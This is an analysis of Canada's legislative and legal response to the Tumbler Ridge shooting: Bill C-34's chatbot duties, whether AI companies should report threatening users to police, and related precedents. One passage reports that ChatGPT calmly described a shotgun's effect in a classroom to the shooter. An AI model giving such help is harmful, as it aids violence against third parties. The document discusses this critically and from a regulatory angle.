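There was good reason to include them, because a dangerous user whom OpenAI bans can switch to another chatbot as easily as open a second ChatGPT account. Eby's staff had also concluded that OpenAI's reporting standards were better than those of similar companies in Canada. If they were right, the pressure after Tumbler Ridge fell on the company whose standards least needed improvement.

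Only the follow-up meeting with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a clear public record. Solomon's staff met the company on the evening of 13 April, and he met its senior leaders the next day. He told the Senate that he had asked about its safety protocols and how it escalates cases.

The meeting had another urgent subject, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos, which may have taken up much of the time. Mythos could find weaknesses in computer systems, and Anthropic had decided to withhold it from the public. Through a programme called Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Senators wanted to know whether Canada would get access. Solomon said he could not yet give details.

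He later told The Logic that it had been "a very productive dialogue" and that he had left confident of the "robust safety measures here in government", referring to Canada's defences against cyberattacks. He did not say what Anthropic's threshold was for going to the police, whether it had a contact at the RCMP, or whether it would review old cases as OpenAI had agreed to do.

There is no public sign of comparable meetings with Google or Meta about reporting users, or of a common approach among the companies. Solomon may have held such meetings privately. He told senators that 48 organisations, including IBM, Telus and Cohere, had signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct for AI. He described the code as non-binding, and the principles he listed, such as transparency and fairness, did not include rules for telling police about a user. The consistent approach he wanted in February would have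 required more specific rules.

### The lawsuits as another source of disclosure

The courts may obtain information that the minister did not. In early September, witnesses to the school shooting, including pupils and staff, announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Eby blamed the lawsuits on the company walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In a social media post that week, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company respected the legal process, the victims and their families, and was still acting in good faith.

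Before a trial, American civil courts can order a company to produce internal documents and make its employees answer questions under oath. The plaintiffs could ask for the record of the June 2025 decision, the date of the new criteria and any flags on the second account, though a settlement could keep much of this confidential. The Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that British Columbia's coroner's inquest would consider the role of AI. The inquest could also reveal some of this information, but a Canadian coroner, like a parliamentary committee, may have difficulty compelling witnesses from California.

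## Did the threat to legislate produce a law?

By early December 2026, the threat had produced a bill but not a law. Bill C-34, which was still before a House of Commons committee, would place legal duties on the companies behind AI chatbots, but it would not require them to tell police about a dangerous user. A new regulator would publish guidelines on when companies should alert police, and each company would have to disclose any criteria it uses to decide.

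### From "hard cases" to Bill C-34

Ministers had not decided whether to legislate on chatbots when Fraser gave his warning in February, and two months later Solomon was still in no hurry. On 30 April he told the audience that "hard cases make bad laws", an old legal saying meaning that a rule written around one terrible case may work badly in ordinary cases. He also wanted to see what CAISI found at OpenAI before regulating.

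Miller, the culture minister, introduced the bill on 10 June. In its announcement, the Government of Canada (2026) argued that there are laws for responding to harm after it happens, but that very little requires online services to prevent it. The first-reading version of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) has the short title Safe Social Media Act. Clause 2 would enact the Digital Safety Act, which contains the rules for companies, and clause 4 would set up the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce them. Section numbers below refer to the Digital Safety Act.

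Much of this design predates the shooting. Geist (2026) points out in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that the 2024 online harms bill, Bill C-63, also had a duty to act responsibly and a Digital Safety Commission. But that bill was aimed at social media. The summons and the public anger behind it probably had the most influence on two additions, a separate set of duties for chatbots and several provisions on notifying police. The best-known part of C-34, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, does not apply to chatbots.

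### Solomon's strategy and privacy bill

Solomon himself put forward a national AI strategy and a privacy bill that June. The strategy, dated 4 June, funds CAISI but does not bind companies. The Digital Safety Act does not mention CAISI and gives the power to demand documents to the new Commission, so CAISI would still depend on OpenAI's consent.

The privacy bill, C-36, followed on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set higher standards for handling children's data and let people request deletion of their information, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). *The Missing Charter Statement* (Geist, 2026) describes the bill as working in partnership with C-34.

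The two bills could also work against each other. Under section 41 of the Digital Safety Act, a social media company that removes content inciting violence must keep it for a year. The chatbot rules contain no such duty. Unless C-36 makes an exception, a banned user might ask a chatbot company to delete violent conversations before anyone reconsiders whether to report them.

### Which chatbots would the bill cover?

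Section 2(1) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets five conditions:

- It communicates over the internet.
- The public in Canada can reach it through a website or an app.
- It answers in natural language, in an adaptive and human-like way.
- People can use it, over repeated exchanges, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy.
- Its developer or operator has not fully scripted its answers.

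A system can meet the fourth condition without being a "companion" app, because it only has to be capable of such use. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify. A model downloaded and run on a home computer probably would not, because it doesn't need to communicate over the internet. A user banned by OpenAI could therefore switch to a chatbot that the law doesn't cover.

Under section 7, a chatbot that meets the definition must also have a "significant number of users" for the duties to apply. Cabinet would set that number by regulation. It could add a smaller service if it was satisfied that the service posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Under sections 2(7) and 127, it could also exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose. The bill contains no user number, so it is not yet possible to list the companies it would cover.

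The bill covers private conversations with chatbots. Section 11 exempts private messaging on social media, but not chatbot conversations, nearly all of which are private.

### What would companies have to do?

A company fulfils the "duty to act responsibly" in section 48 by complying with sections 49 to 57 and with any order to give researchers access to data, so the duty is narrower than it sounds. The law firm Torys (2026) describes it as tailored to the type of service.

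Under the first part of the duty, set out in section 49, the company must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence and content that encourages a child to self-harm. Section 53 adds harmful behaviour, such as posing as a human, using manipulative techniques to deepen a user's emotional attachment, or encouraging acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

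These sections regulate what the chatbot says, so a user's violent messages do not put the company in breach of section 49.

Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury. The chatbot must then "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user deal with a human being. This is stricter than OpenAI's February promise to show people local services, because a list of helplines would not be enough if nobody was answering. But as with that promise, the user can ignore the suggestion.

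Each company must also submit a digital safety plan to the Commission under section 58. The plan must assess the risks of the service, describe the measures against them and explain how the company knows whether they work. Two items bear directly on Tumbler Ridge:

- Paragraph 58(1)(f) covers the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force.
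- Paragraph 58(1)(g) covers the number of times it notified police, which forces it notified and in what circumstances.

The company must publish the plan, but must leave out the circumstances of police reports and any other details about them that could prejudice an investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. OpenAI might argue that its detailed criteria are confidential technical information, but the Commission would still see them, which would largely address Solomon's complaint about a "black box". The public would normally learn at least the total number of reports, which OpenAI has not published.

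### The Commission's powers and the penalties

The Commission would have three to five full-time members, appointed by cabinet. Section 73 would give it the powers of a superior court, which Solomon did not have in February, to summon people and make them give evidence on oath and produce documents. Its inspectors could demand information under section 80 from anyone who holds it, and enter premises with a warrant or the occupant's consent. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe that a company was breaking the act, it could order changes under section 81 and enforce the order through the Federal Court under section 82.

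Compelling employees in San Francisco would still be difficult, for much the same reason that parliamentary committees struggle to reach witnesses abroad. The fines give a foreign company a stronger reason to co-operate. Under section 88, the penalty for breaking the act can reach C$10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater. The 3% is greater for any company with annual revenue above about C$333 million. Section 4 includes the revenue of the whole corporate group, and section 84 treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

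Section 107 makes it an offence to disobey an order of the Commission, or to obstruct or mislead it. Fines can reach C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company has a defence if it shows that it exercised due diligence.

Employees could also write to the Commission and ask it to keep their identity confidential, under sections 65 and 66. This would give staff who disagreed with a decision not to call police, as some at OpenAI reportedly did in June 2025, an official body outside the company to approach. But sections 65 to 67 protect only the employee's identity, and do not forbid an employer from punishing someone it identifies by other means.

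### Does the bill require a company to tell police?

The threat to legislate did not produce a law. Section 17 of the bill, which covers reports to police, places an obligation on the Commission, not on the company. The Commission "must issue guidelines" on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. Section 123 requires the Commission to consult the RCMP first, and section 122 requires it to consult the federal privacy commissioner and explain why if it rejects a recommendation.

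Companies could ignore the guidelines without penalty, because section 83 allows penalties for breaking the act, its regulations or an order, but does not mention guidelines.

The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The table compares this test with the others that have come up in the case.

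| Test | What it looks for | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threshold, June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" of violence | OpenAI refers the user |
| OpenAI's newer criteria | Possible risk of imminent violence, even without a stated target, means or timing | OpenAI can refer the user |
| PIPEDA, paragraph 7(3)(d) | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the information concerns an offence committed, under way or about to happen | The company may tell the authorities |
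| Bill C-34, section 17 | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury to another person | Guidelines advise when the company should tell the RCMP |

Section 17 has the lowest threshold of the four. In Canadian law, reasonable suspicion concerns a possibility, while reasonable belief requires something closer to a probability. Section 17 also does not require the danger to be imminent. But this threshold only defines the kind of content that the guidelines must address. The Commission would decide when a company should report that content, and could recommend waiting for signs that violence was near.

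The low test could conflict with privacy law. A company might have enough evidence to suspect a risk but not enough to believe an offence was about to happen. The guidelines could then recommend a report that PIPEDA does not clearly permit, unless the situation was an emergency. PIPEDA's exception for disclosures "required by law" would not cover the report, because a guideline is not a legal requirement. Parliament could fix this in either bill by expressly permitting reports that follow the guidelines.

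The bill might still allow a rule that requires companies to call the police. Section 52 obliges companies to take any measures set by regulation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and section 126 lets the Commission write those regulations. Read literally, "measures" could include a call to police. But a company would have a good argument against that reading, because section 17 deals with police reports separately and uses the word "should".

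Section 128 supports that reply. It requires the minister to begin reviewing the act within three years of that section coming into force. The resulting report must analyse how well companies' voluntary measures have worked and recommend whether to oblige companies to notify police. There would be little point in asking for that recommendation if the bill already imposed the obligation or left it to the Commission. The government has in effect postponed the decision by several years, though a later Parliament could make it sooner.

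### How would the bill have applied in June 2025?

Suppose the act had been fully in force when OpenAI found the shooter's first account, with ChatGPT as a regulated service and the guidelines published.

1. Detecting the conversations. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Section 12 states that the act does not require a company to search proactively for harmful content, so this kind of monitoring would have remained largely voluntary. OpenAI would still have needed some way to recognise a crisis during a conversation in order to comply with section 51.

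2. Responding to the user. If she expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, ChatGPT would have had to break off and direct her to a crisis service with a person available. It is unclear whether she did. Mother Jones reported discussions of an attack on a real shopping mall, but a user who presents an attack as fiction may not have expressed an intention to carry it out.

3. Controlling ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would have needed adequate measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging violence. A single bad answer would not prove a violation, because the duty is to have adequate measures.

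4. Reviewing and banning the account. The bill requires neither. It also has no specific rule on detecting a banned user who returns, so OpenAI's failure to find the second account would not in itself have broken the act.

5. Telling police. The guidelines might well have advised a report. OpenAI considered a referral at the time and has since said that it would make one under its newer criteria, which suggests that the content was at least suspicious. But it could have kept to its own threshold and lawfully stayed silent.

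6. Accounting for the decision. The safety plan would have included OpenAI's criteria and the number of reports it made to police. It would not have had to include the cases in which the company considered a report and decided against it, so the plan need not have mentioned this account.

The most useful difference might have come before June. The Commission could have read in OpenAI's plan that reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning", compared this with its own guidelines and asked the company to explain the gap. It could not have ordered OpenAI to lower the threshold, but the company would have had to justify it before the shooting.

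The third step exposes a gap in the definitions. Content "incites violence" if it actively encourages or threatens an attack. Practical help, such as "training, skills or expertise", appears only in the definition of terrorism and violent extremism content, which requires a political, religious or ideological purpose. A chatbot's calm description of the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, which ChatGPT reportedly gave, might therefore fall outside both definitions if the user had no such purpose. The Commission could close the gap by adding this chatbot behaviour to the list in section 53 by regulation.

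The shooter may also have been 17 in June 2025, and the bill treats anyone under 18 as a child. If she was, Section 21 would have required whatever child-protection features the regulations set, which could include parental controls. Their effect would have depended on whether ChatGPT had her age or an estimate of it.

### British Columbia's response

Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill the day after Miller introduced it. She said it could not come soon enough, but that it lacked a rule the province had asked for after Tumbler Ridge, requiring AI companies to report violent content to police. Miller had told her the government wanted guidelines on companies' responsibility to report certain content, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

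Her reading was correct. Under the bill, a company could set and follow its own threshold instead of the Commission's. It would have to show the Commission that threshold, which is an improvement, but it could still choose not to report, the option that had worried Eby.

After Mother Jones published its article in September, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code as well. She said the "right" changes would create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies. Fraser's office replied that criminal law was already "technology-neutral" and pointed to C-34. Prime Minister Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the current session, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

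Robert Diab, the Thompson Rivers law professor, told the same news agency that the Criminal Code did not need changing. He thought existing offences, together with C-34, would give police and prosecutors adequate tools, and that the new legal duties would make such cases easier to argue in court. His argument is stronger for a chatbot that encourages violence than for a company that fails to report it, because the bill creates a legal duty in the first case but only a guideline in the second. A plaintiff could still try to use the guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

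### Criticism from safety and privacy advocates

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an "important first step" if it was well put together and the regulations were well implemented, Global News reported in June. Much depends on that condition, because the number of users that brings a chatbot under the act, the guidelines on police reports and any detailed rules on how a chatbot handles a crisis would all come later. The bill also gives less guidance on what "adequate" means for chatbots than for social media. Section 32 lists factors for judging a social media company's measures, such as their effectiveness and the size of the service, but section 49, on chatbots, has no such list.

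Others fear that the bill would expose too many conversations to police. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article on the website of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil liberties group, argues that section 51 requires chatbots to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the RCMP. This misreads the section, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service but does not require the company to send the conversation anywhere.

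The article's concern about section 58 is more reasonable. A company that has to show its reporting criteria to a regulator may decide it is safer to report more people, even though the law does not require it. The bill offers some protection against other uses of the conversations. Safety plans must not contain personal information, and researchers' access to company data excludes the conversations. These limits do not restrict what a company voluntarily gives to police.

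### The October Charter statement

The justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill may affect rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The statement for C-34 appeared on 19 October, more than four months after the bill. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the rights the bill may affect, including freedom of expression and the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure. The right against unreasonable search or seizure protects people from unreasonable state intrusion into what they reasonably expect to be private. Any law that authorises a search must intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

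That protection is relevant to the choice between a guideline and a duty to report. When a company decides for itself to call police, it is harder to argue that the state has searched the user's conversations. If the law required companies to hand over conversations, the government would have to justify the intrusion more directly. This may be one reason section 17 uses the word "should", though a court might ask how voluntary a report is when a regulator has recommended it.

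Geist thinks the statement is weak. He writes that most of it repeats the statement for Bill C-63 and that the new part assesses the social media age rules. If so, it can contain little new analysis of the provisions on chatbots and police reports, which are among the main differences between C-34 and the earlier bill.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In late October, MPs from several parties were eager to move the bill forward, but the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois wanted more transparency about the new regulator. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas saw "big questions" about the scope of its authority, according to *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* (Collins, 2026). The House of Commons heritage committee then heard witnesses, including a paediatrician who wanted the bill passed quickly because of the dangers of social media and AI chatbots, according to *Experts cite child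 suicide, trafficking* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

Miller appeared before the committee on 1 December, where Conservative MPs asked whether the bill could lead to online censorship. He told reporters afterwards that he was open to "reasonable" amendments but considered the bill's protections for free expression adequate, according to *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026). *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of extending the bill to those platforms.

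On 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on the blog MediaPolicy.ca. Because the Liberals have a majority, howardalaw argues, Miller will decide which opposition amendments get serious consideration. Howardalaw expects the main disputes to be over the social media age rules and the definition of hateful content, neither of which would affect when a chatbot company has to call police.

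Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge at the committee, but as an example of the real-world consequences of online hate. A duty to report would require amending section 17 or adding a new section, and he had already offered Sharma guidelines instead.

The bill is likely to pass, and Diab thinks so too, but it still has to get through the rest of the Commons and the Senate. Even then, section 130 lets cabinet decide when each part takes effect and sets no deadline. Cabinet could bring the crisis rules into force fairly soon, once it has set the number of users. The guidelines on calling police would take longer, because the government must first appoint the Commission, which must then consult the RCMP and the privacy commissioner.

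## Should AI companies have to report threatening users to police?

There is a good case for a narrow duty to report, which would apply when a company's own reviewers have read a user's conversations and believe that the user may kill or seriously injure someone. The case for a broad duty to report anything suspicious is poor, because police would receive far more mistaken reports than real ones. Much of the disagreement among Canadian experts after Tumbler Ridge is about whether a law could stay narrow in practice.

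### The case for a duty

OpenAI already monitors its users. Its software flagged the shooter's account, and its employees read the conversations. A duty to report would therefore have determined what the company had to do with what it found, without introducing surveillance.

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, doubts that a private company should decide whether to report a user to police. In *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, he argues that OpenAI had software engineers and content moderators, rather than forensic psychologists, make a clinical kind of judgment. He says the ban addressed the company's liability but left the user "disconnected from any intervention pathway". His point about staff applies less now that mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI with difficult cases, but the company still chooses the experts and makes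 the decision.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they can do. A needless report may lead to a frightening police visit, while a missed one may lead to deaths. Giansante, writing in her own name on CIPPIC's website, argues that companies will keep leaning towards inaction as long as they face no consequences for silence. Silence has more consequences now than it did in June 2025, since OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over it. But lawsuits set standards slowly and unevenly, and they start after people have died.

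Solomon accepted the general point in April, when he told the Senate of Canada that "we will not rely simply on self-regulation".

Opponents answer that a company can be accountable without a duty to report. Geist thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether it followed it. He would make companies publish their thresholds for disclosing information to police and the number of disclosures they make each year. If the thresholds proved too strict, he would have the government develop uniform rules. Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders criticise a bad one, but the company could ignore the criticism.

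Diab questions how much a report would have added in this case. Police already knew the shooter, who had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, while OpenAI had only her conversations. But a report would have given police those conversations, which they could not otherwise see, though nobody can say whether officers would then have stopped her.

### The case against

Diab mainly objects that a duty to report would require companies to predict violence from very little information. People use chatbots to write crime novels, play out video game scenarios and vent. A professional assessing a threat also considers the person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, which a chatbot company rarely knows. He argues that if the law penalized companies for not reporting, they would protect themselves by reporting doubtful cases.

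Some of those reports would hurt people. Geist warns that harmless users could face "police investigations or worse". Bélisle-Pipon, who wants a duty to report, also worries about sending armed police straight to someone's door. He would send most reports to trained threat assessors first.

Users in distress might also stop confiding in chatbots. Diab expects conversations about difficult emotions to change or stop if people think anything they type could reach the police. Privacy advocates told The Logic (2026) that efforts to prevent another tragedy could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges. If someone close to violence says nothing, the chatbot cannot direct them to help and the company has nothing to report, so their silence could lead to deaths. Diab does not estimate how large this effect would be. OpenAI already says publicly that it refers some users to police, so a law would add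 to an existing fear.

Geist's privacy objection goes beyond chatbots. Most of what people write passes through a technology company, and he sees no significant difference between monitoring chats for the police and having Google do the same with email. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, replied that chatbots are different because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive, according to BetaKit. She is right about the difference, but it is a better reason to control what chatbots say than to report what users say. McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy similarly argues that the response can't simply be to make companies monitor and report private conversations, and that regulators should look at how companies design their products.

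Police would also have to handle the reports. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what passes through ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems.

Emily Laidlaw, the University of Calgary cybersecurity law expert, is between the two sides. In a Canadian Press report carried by 620 CKRM, she said a reporting rule should be considered, and that police should investigate a real concern about people's safety "even if it's not imminent". But she said sending police every suspicion is "just not workable", because they lack the capacity and the reports would include a lot of harmless behaviour. She did not want people to think the government had overlooked an easy fix.

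Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary agreements with the major AI companies, modeled on Solomon's with OpenAI, and bring more police and mental-health expertise into the companies' procedures. This would avoid the incentive to over-report. But Solomon's agreement has produced few public results.

### How many false alarms?

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show why a detector that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms.

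Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users in Canada, about half the population, and 20 of them are planning violence. An automated detector catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users.

- True flags: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False flags: 0.001 × 19,999,980 ≈ 20,000

The detector wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand. Because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

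Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they refer 90% of the truly dangerous users to police, and 1% of the others.

- True reports: 0.90 × 19 ≈ 17
- False reports: 0.01 × 20,000 = 200

Police now receive about 217 reports, and one in 13 concerns a real plan. The table shows what happens if the company tightens or loosens its referral threshold, and if it also makes the detector more sensitive.

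| Illustrative setting | Share of true flags referred | Share of false flags referred | True reports | False reports | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 50% | 0.1% | About 10 | 20 | 1 in 3 |
| Original example | 90% | 1% | 17 | 200 | 1 in 13 |
| Looser threshold | 95% | 5% | 18 | 1,000 | 1 in 56 |
| Looser threshold, and a detector that catches 99% but wrongly flags 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 19 | 5,000 | 1 in 267 |

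A company that moves from the strict threshold to the original one would find seven or eight more dangerous users and make 180 more false reports, a tradeoff many people would accept. Loosening the threshold again would find one more dangerous user and add 800 false reports. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is general because a company that already catches most dangerous users has few left to find.

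The objection about police capacity therefore depends on the threshold. If these figures covered a year, 200 false reports would be about four a week across Canada, which police could probably manage. Five thousand would be about 14 a day, and police would have to check records and perhaps visit a home for each one.

The result also depends on how rare such users are. If only two of the 20 million were planning violence, the original settings would still produce 200 false reports but fewer than two true ones.

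Counting reports as true or false leaves out some benefits and harms. Someone who is not planning an attack may still need help, and police may fail to prevent an attack even when a report is correct. Users also lose privacy before anyone calls the police, even under a voluntary system. In the original example, employees read the conversations of 20,000 harmless people.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

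Canadian federal law already requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material. Under section 3 of *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child sexual abuse* (Department of Justice Canada, 2011), a provider must notify police if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has used its service to commit a child sexual abuse material offence.

Several of its rules would suit a chatbot law:

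- Section 6 does not require or authorise companies to search for the material.
- Section 7 protects a company from civil lawsuits over a report made in good faith.
- Section 10 punishes only a company that knowingly breaks the law. The maximum fine is C$10,000 for a first offence and C$100,000 from the third.
- Section 5 forbids a company to reveal a report if doing so could prejudice an investigation. PIPEDA's emergency exception, by contrast, requires the company to inform the person it reported.

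Punishing only knowing violations would partly address Diab's concern, since a company that honestly misjudged a difficult case would not be breaking the law. Legal protection for reports adds to the concern, because it makes reporting the safer choice whenever a company is in doubt.

The comparison fails because the evidence is different. A reviewer can compare an image with a legal definition, and possessing or sharing the image is itself the crime, whereas a violent conversation is usually lawful and the reviewer has to guess what the user will do next. Timing also matters much less with images. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of American AI companies' referral policies, points out that the equivalent American duty applies once a company knows of apparent abuse material, whether or not any harm is imminent.

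If the duty to report begins when a company learns of a threat, copying the rule against requiring searches would let the company avoid the duty by monitoring users less. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* warns that AI companies might do this. Parliament could require monitoring to prevent it, but it would then be ordering the surveillance that Geist and Zajko fear. A milder option is to make companies tell a regulator how they monitor, so that the regulator would at least see any cutback.

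The existing law also shows how easily a foreign chatbot company could fall outside a Canadian reporting duty. It covers internet access, content hosting and email, and many people have read this narrowly, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-16* (2025). Parliament passed amendments in 2026 to add services for "interpersonal communication", but they were not in force at the end of September, and a conversation with a machine may not count as interpersonal.

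The amended section 3, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, requires a provider to notify police only if the offence involved a computer in Canada that the provider controls and that stores the material. The same condition in a threat-reporting law would exempt a company that kept its Canadian users' conversations on American servers. A law on threats would work better if it depended on where the user is.

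### The public safety exception in *Smith v. Jones*

The other Canadian model comes from a case about a psychiatrist. In 1997 "Jones", who was facing trial for attacking a sex worker in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, told the psychiatrist, "Dr. Smith", that the attack was a "trial run" and that he planned to kill others. Jones's lawyer had arranged the interview, so solicitor-client privilege, the strongest confidentiality in Canadian law, protected what he said. When Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not hear his concerns, he asked a court to let him disclose them.

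He won. The ruling, also indexed as the Supreme Court of Canada's *Jones v. Smith* (1999), sets out three tests for breaking privilege to protect the public:

- Clarity: there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group.
- Seriousness: the risk is of death or serious bodily harm, which can include serious psychological harm.
- Imminence: the danger is urgent.

Courts weigh the three factors together, and the importance of each varies with the facts. A disclosure should contain only what is necessary to protect the public, but the judges disagreed about what that meant. Six allowed the psychiatrist to reveal both his opinion and what Jones had told him, while three would have allowed only the opinion.

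A company deciding whether to report a user could apply the same tests. If a danger to life can override a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, it can surely override the privacy of a chat with a company that owes no such duty. The company could also follow the limit on disclosure by sending police the threatening passages and leaving out months of unrelated conversation.

Seriousness is the easiest test to apply to the June 2025 account, since the subject was gun violence. Clarity is harder to judge, because the court thought a threat against everyone in a city might be too vague, and many chatbot users name no target at all. The shooter had reportedly discussed attacking a real shopping mall, which is more specific than a city but less specific than a named person. Wayne Renke, a law professor at the University of Alberta, argues in *Secrets and Lives*, his commentary on the case, that the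 court put too much weight on clarity, since someone who threatens to kill a random stranger that day is plainly dangerous.

The ruling gives imminence a broader meaning than usual. Renke notes that the court required "a sense of urgency" but set no time limit, and that even a danger several years away could qualify if it was serious and definite enough. This standard is closer to Laidlaw's position than to the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI looked for in 2025.

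But the case does not establish a duty to report. The trial judge ordered the psychiatrist to tell the authorities. The Court of Appeal changed this to permission, because the psychiatrist had used a procedure that let a court declare his rights but not impose duties, and the Supreme Court upheld that result. The law firm Wise Health Law reads the decision as expressly leaving open whether a duty exists. Bélisle-Pipon is therefore too confident when he describes a therapist's duty to warn as well established in Canada. He bases it on provincial mental health laws and on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling about a patient who had told his therapist whom he meant to kill. Renke wrote in 1999 that Alberta's professional code required lawyers to disclose a client's confidences to prevent a likely death, while British Columbia's only permitted it.

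The psychiatrist also had far better evidence than a chatbot company normally would. He was an experienced specialist who questioned Jones in person for 90 minutes and concluded that Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies. Even so, Renke points out that psychiatrists struggle to predict dangerousness any better than other people do. Companies also could not take each case to court for permission, as the psychiatrist did. The Supreme Court did not rule in his case until almost 20 months after the interview.

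### What the privacy commissioners said about disclosure

The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy commissioners published joint findings on ChatGPT on 6 May 2026, but the findings do not settle whether AI companies should have to report threatening users to police. *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (Dufresne, 2026) lists concerns mainly about the personal information OpenAI used to train the model, consent, accuracy and people's access to their own data, and does not mention police referrals among them. Asked about Tumbler Ridge that day, Philippe Dufresne, the federal commissioner, called the duty to disclose risks "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up, according to CKOM. He also said that "Canadians have to be protected".

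The findings give some support to those who fear surveillance. The commissioners concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information for training, some of it sensitive. A reporting law should not give such companies a reason to collect and keep more.

OpenAI also agreed to tell users within three months that it may review their chats and use them for training, and to advise them not to share sensitive information. This is fairer to users, but people who know that an employee may read their chats may not expect the police to see them. A law that required companies to report users should also require them to warn users plainly that their chats could be passed to police.

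### Who should set the threshold, receive the reports and check the decisions?

Parliament could write the threshold into a statute, leave it to a regulator or leave it to companies. Bill C-34 takes a middle course, with official guidelines that companies may ignore. Laidlaw expects a legal minimum would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI says it had. If she is right, the law might hold other companies to OpenAI's standard, but it would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025. To change that decision, the law would have had to cover serious threats that were not yet imminent.

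A chatbot law could borrow wording from Renke's proposal for lawyers, which would have allowed disclosure when there are "reasonable and probable grounds" to believe that a client poses a risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. The law could make disclosure a duty once a human reviewer had reached that belief. This standard requires more evidence than the suspicion mentioned in Bill C-34, so it should reduce false reports, and it does not require a date or a plan. The regulator could work out the details with police, clinicians and privacy experts. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* also recommends that companies publish the deciding factors in advance and have a person review every case before a referral.

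It is still unclear whether that rule would have required OpenAI to report the shooter. Some employees reportedly saw signs of real-world violence, but others may not have.

Reports could go straight to police or to a separate body that screens them. Bélisle-Pipon favours an independent commission with trained threat assessors, and Diab compares the idea to Canada's financial intelligence agency, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides what to pass on. Diab thinks such a body would reduce over-reporting but would still have to work from "fragments of language" without knowing the person's circumstances. It could do better with access to police and medical records, but that would intrude considerably further on privacy. Screening takes time, so urgent threats should go directly to police and less urgent ones to the commission.

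Someone outside the company should also check its decisions. Geist's annual totals would show how many users a company reported, but not whether it chose the right ones. An auditor would need to read a sample of cases, including some the company decided not to report, because the shooter's account would have been among those. OpenAI has already accepted regular supervision on privacy, agreeing to send the privacy commissioners quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments to them.

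Police should report on results too. The 2026 amendments to the child abuse reporting law would let cabinet require the police body that receives companies' notifications to report on them to ministers every year. A similar report on threats could show how many notifications led to an arrest, a seized weapon or medical help, and how many led to nothing. Parliament could use those figures to decide whether to loosen or tighten the reporting threshold.
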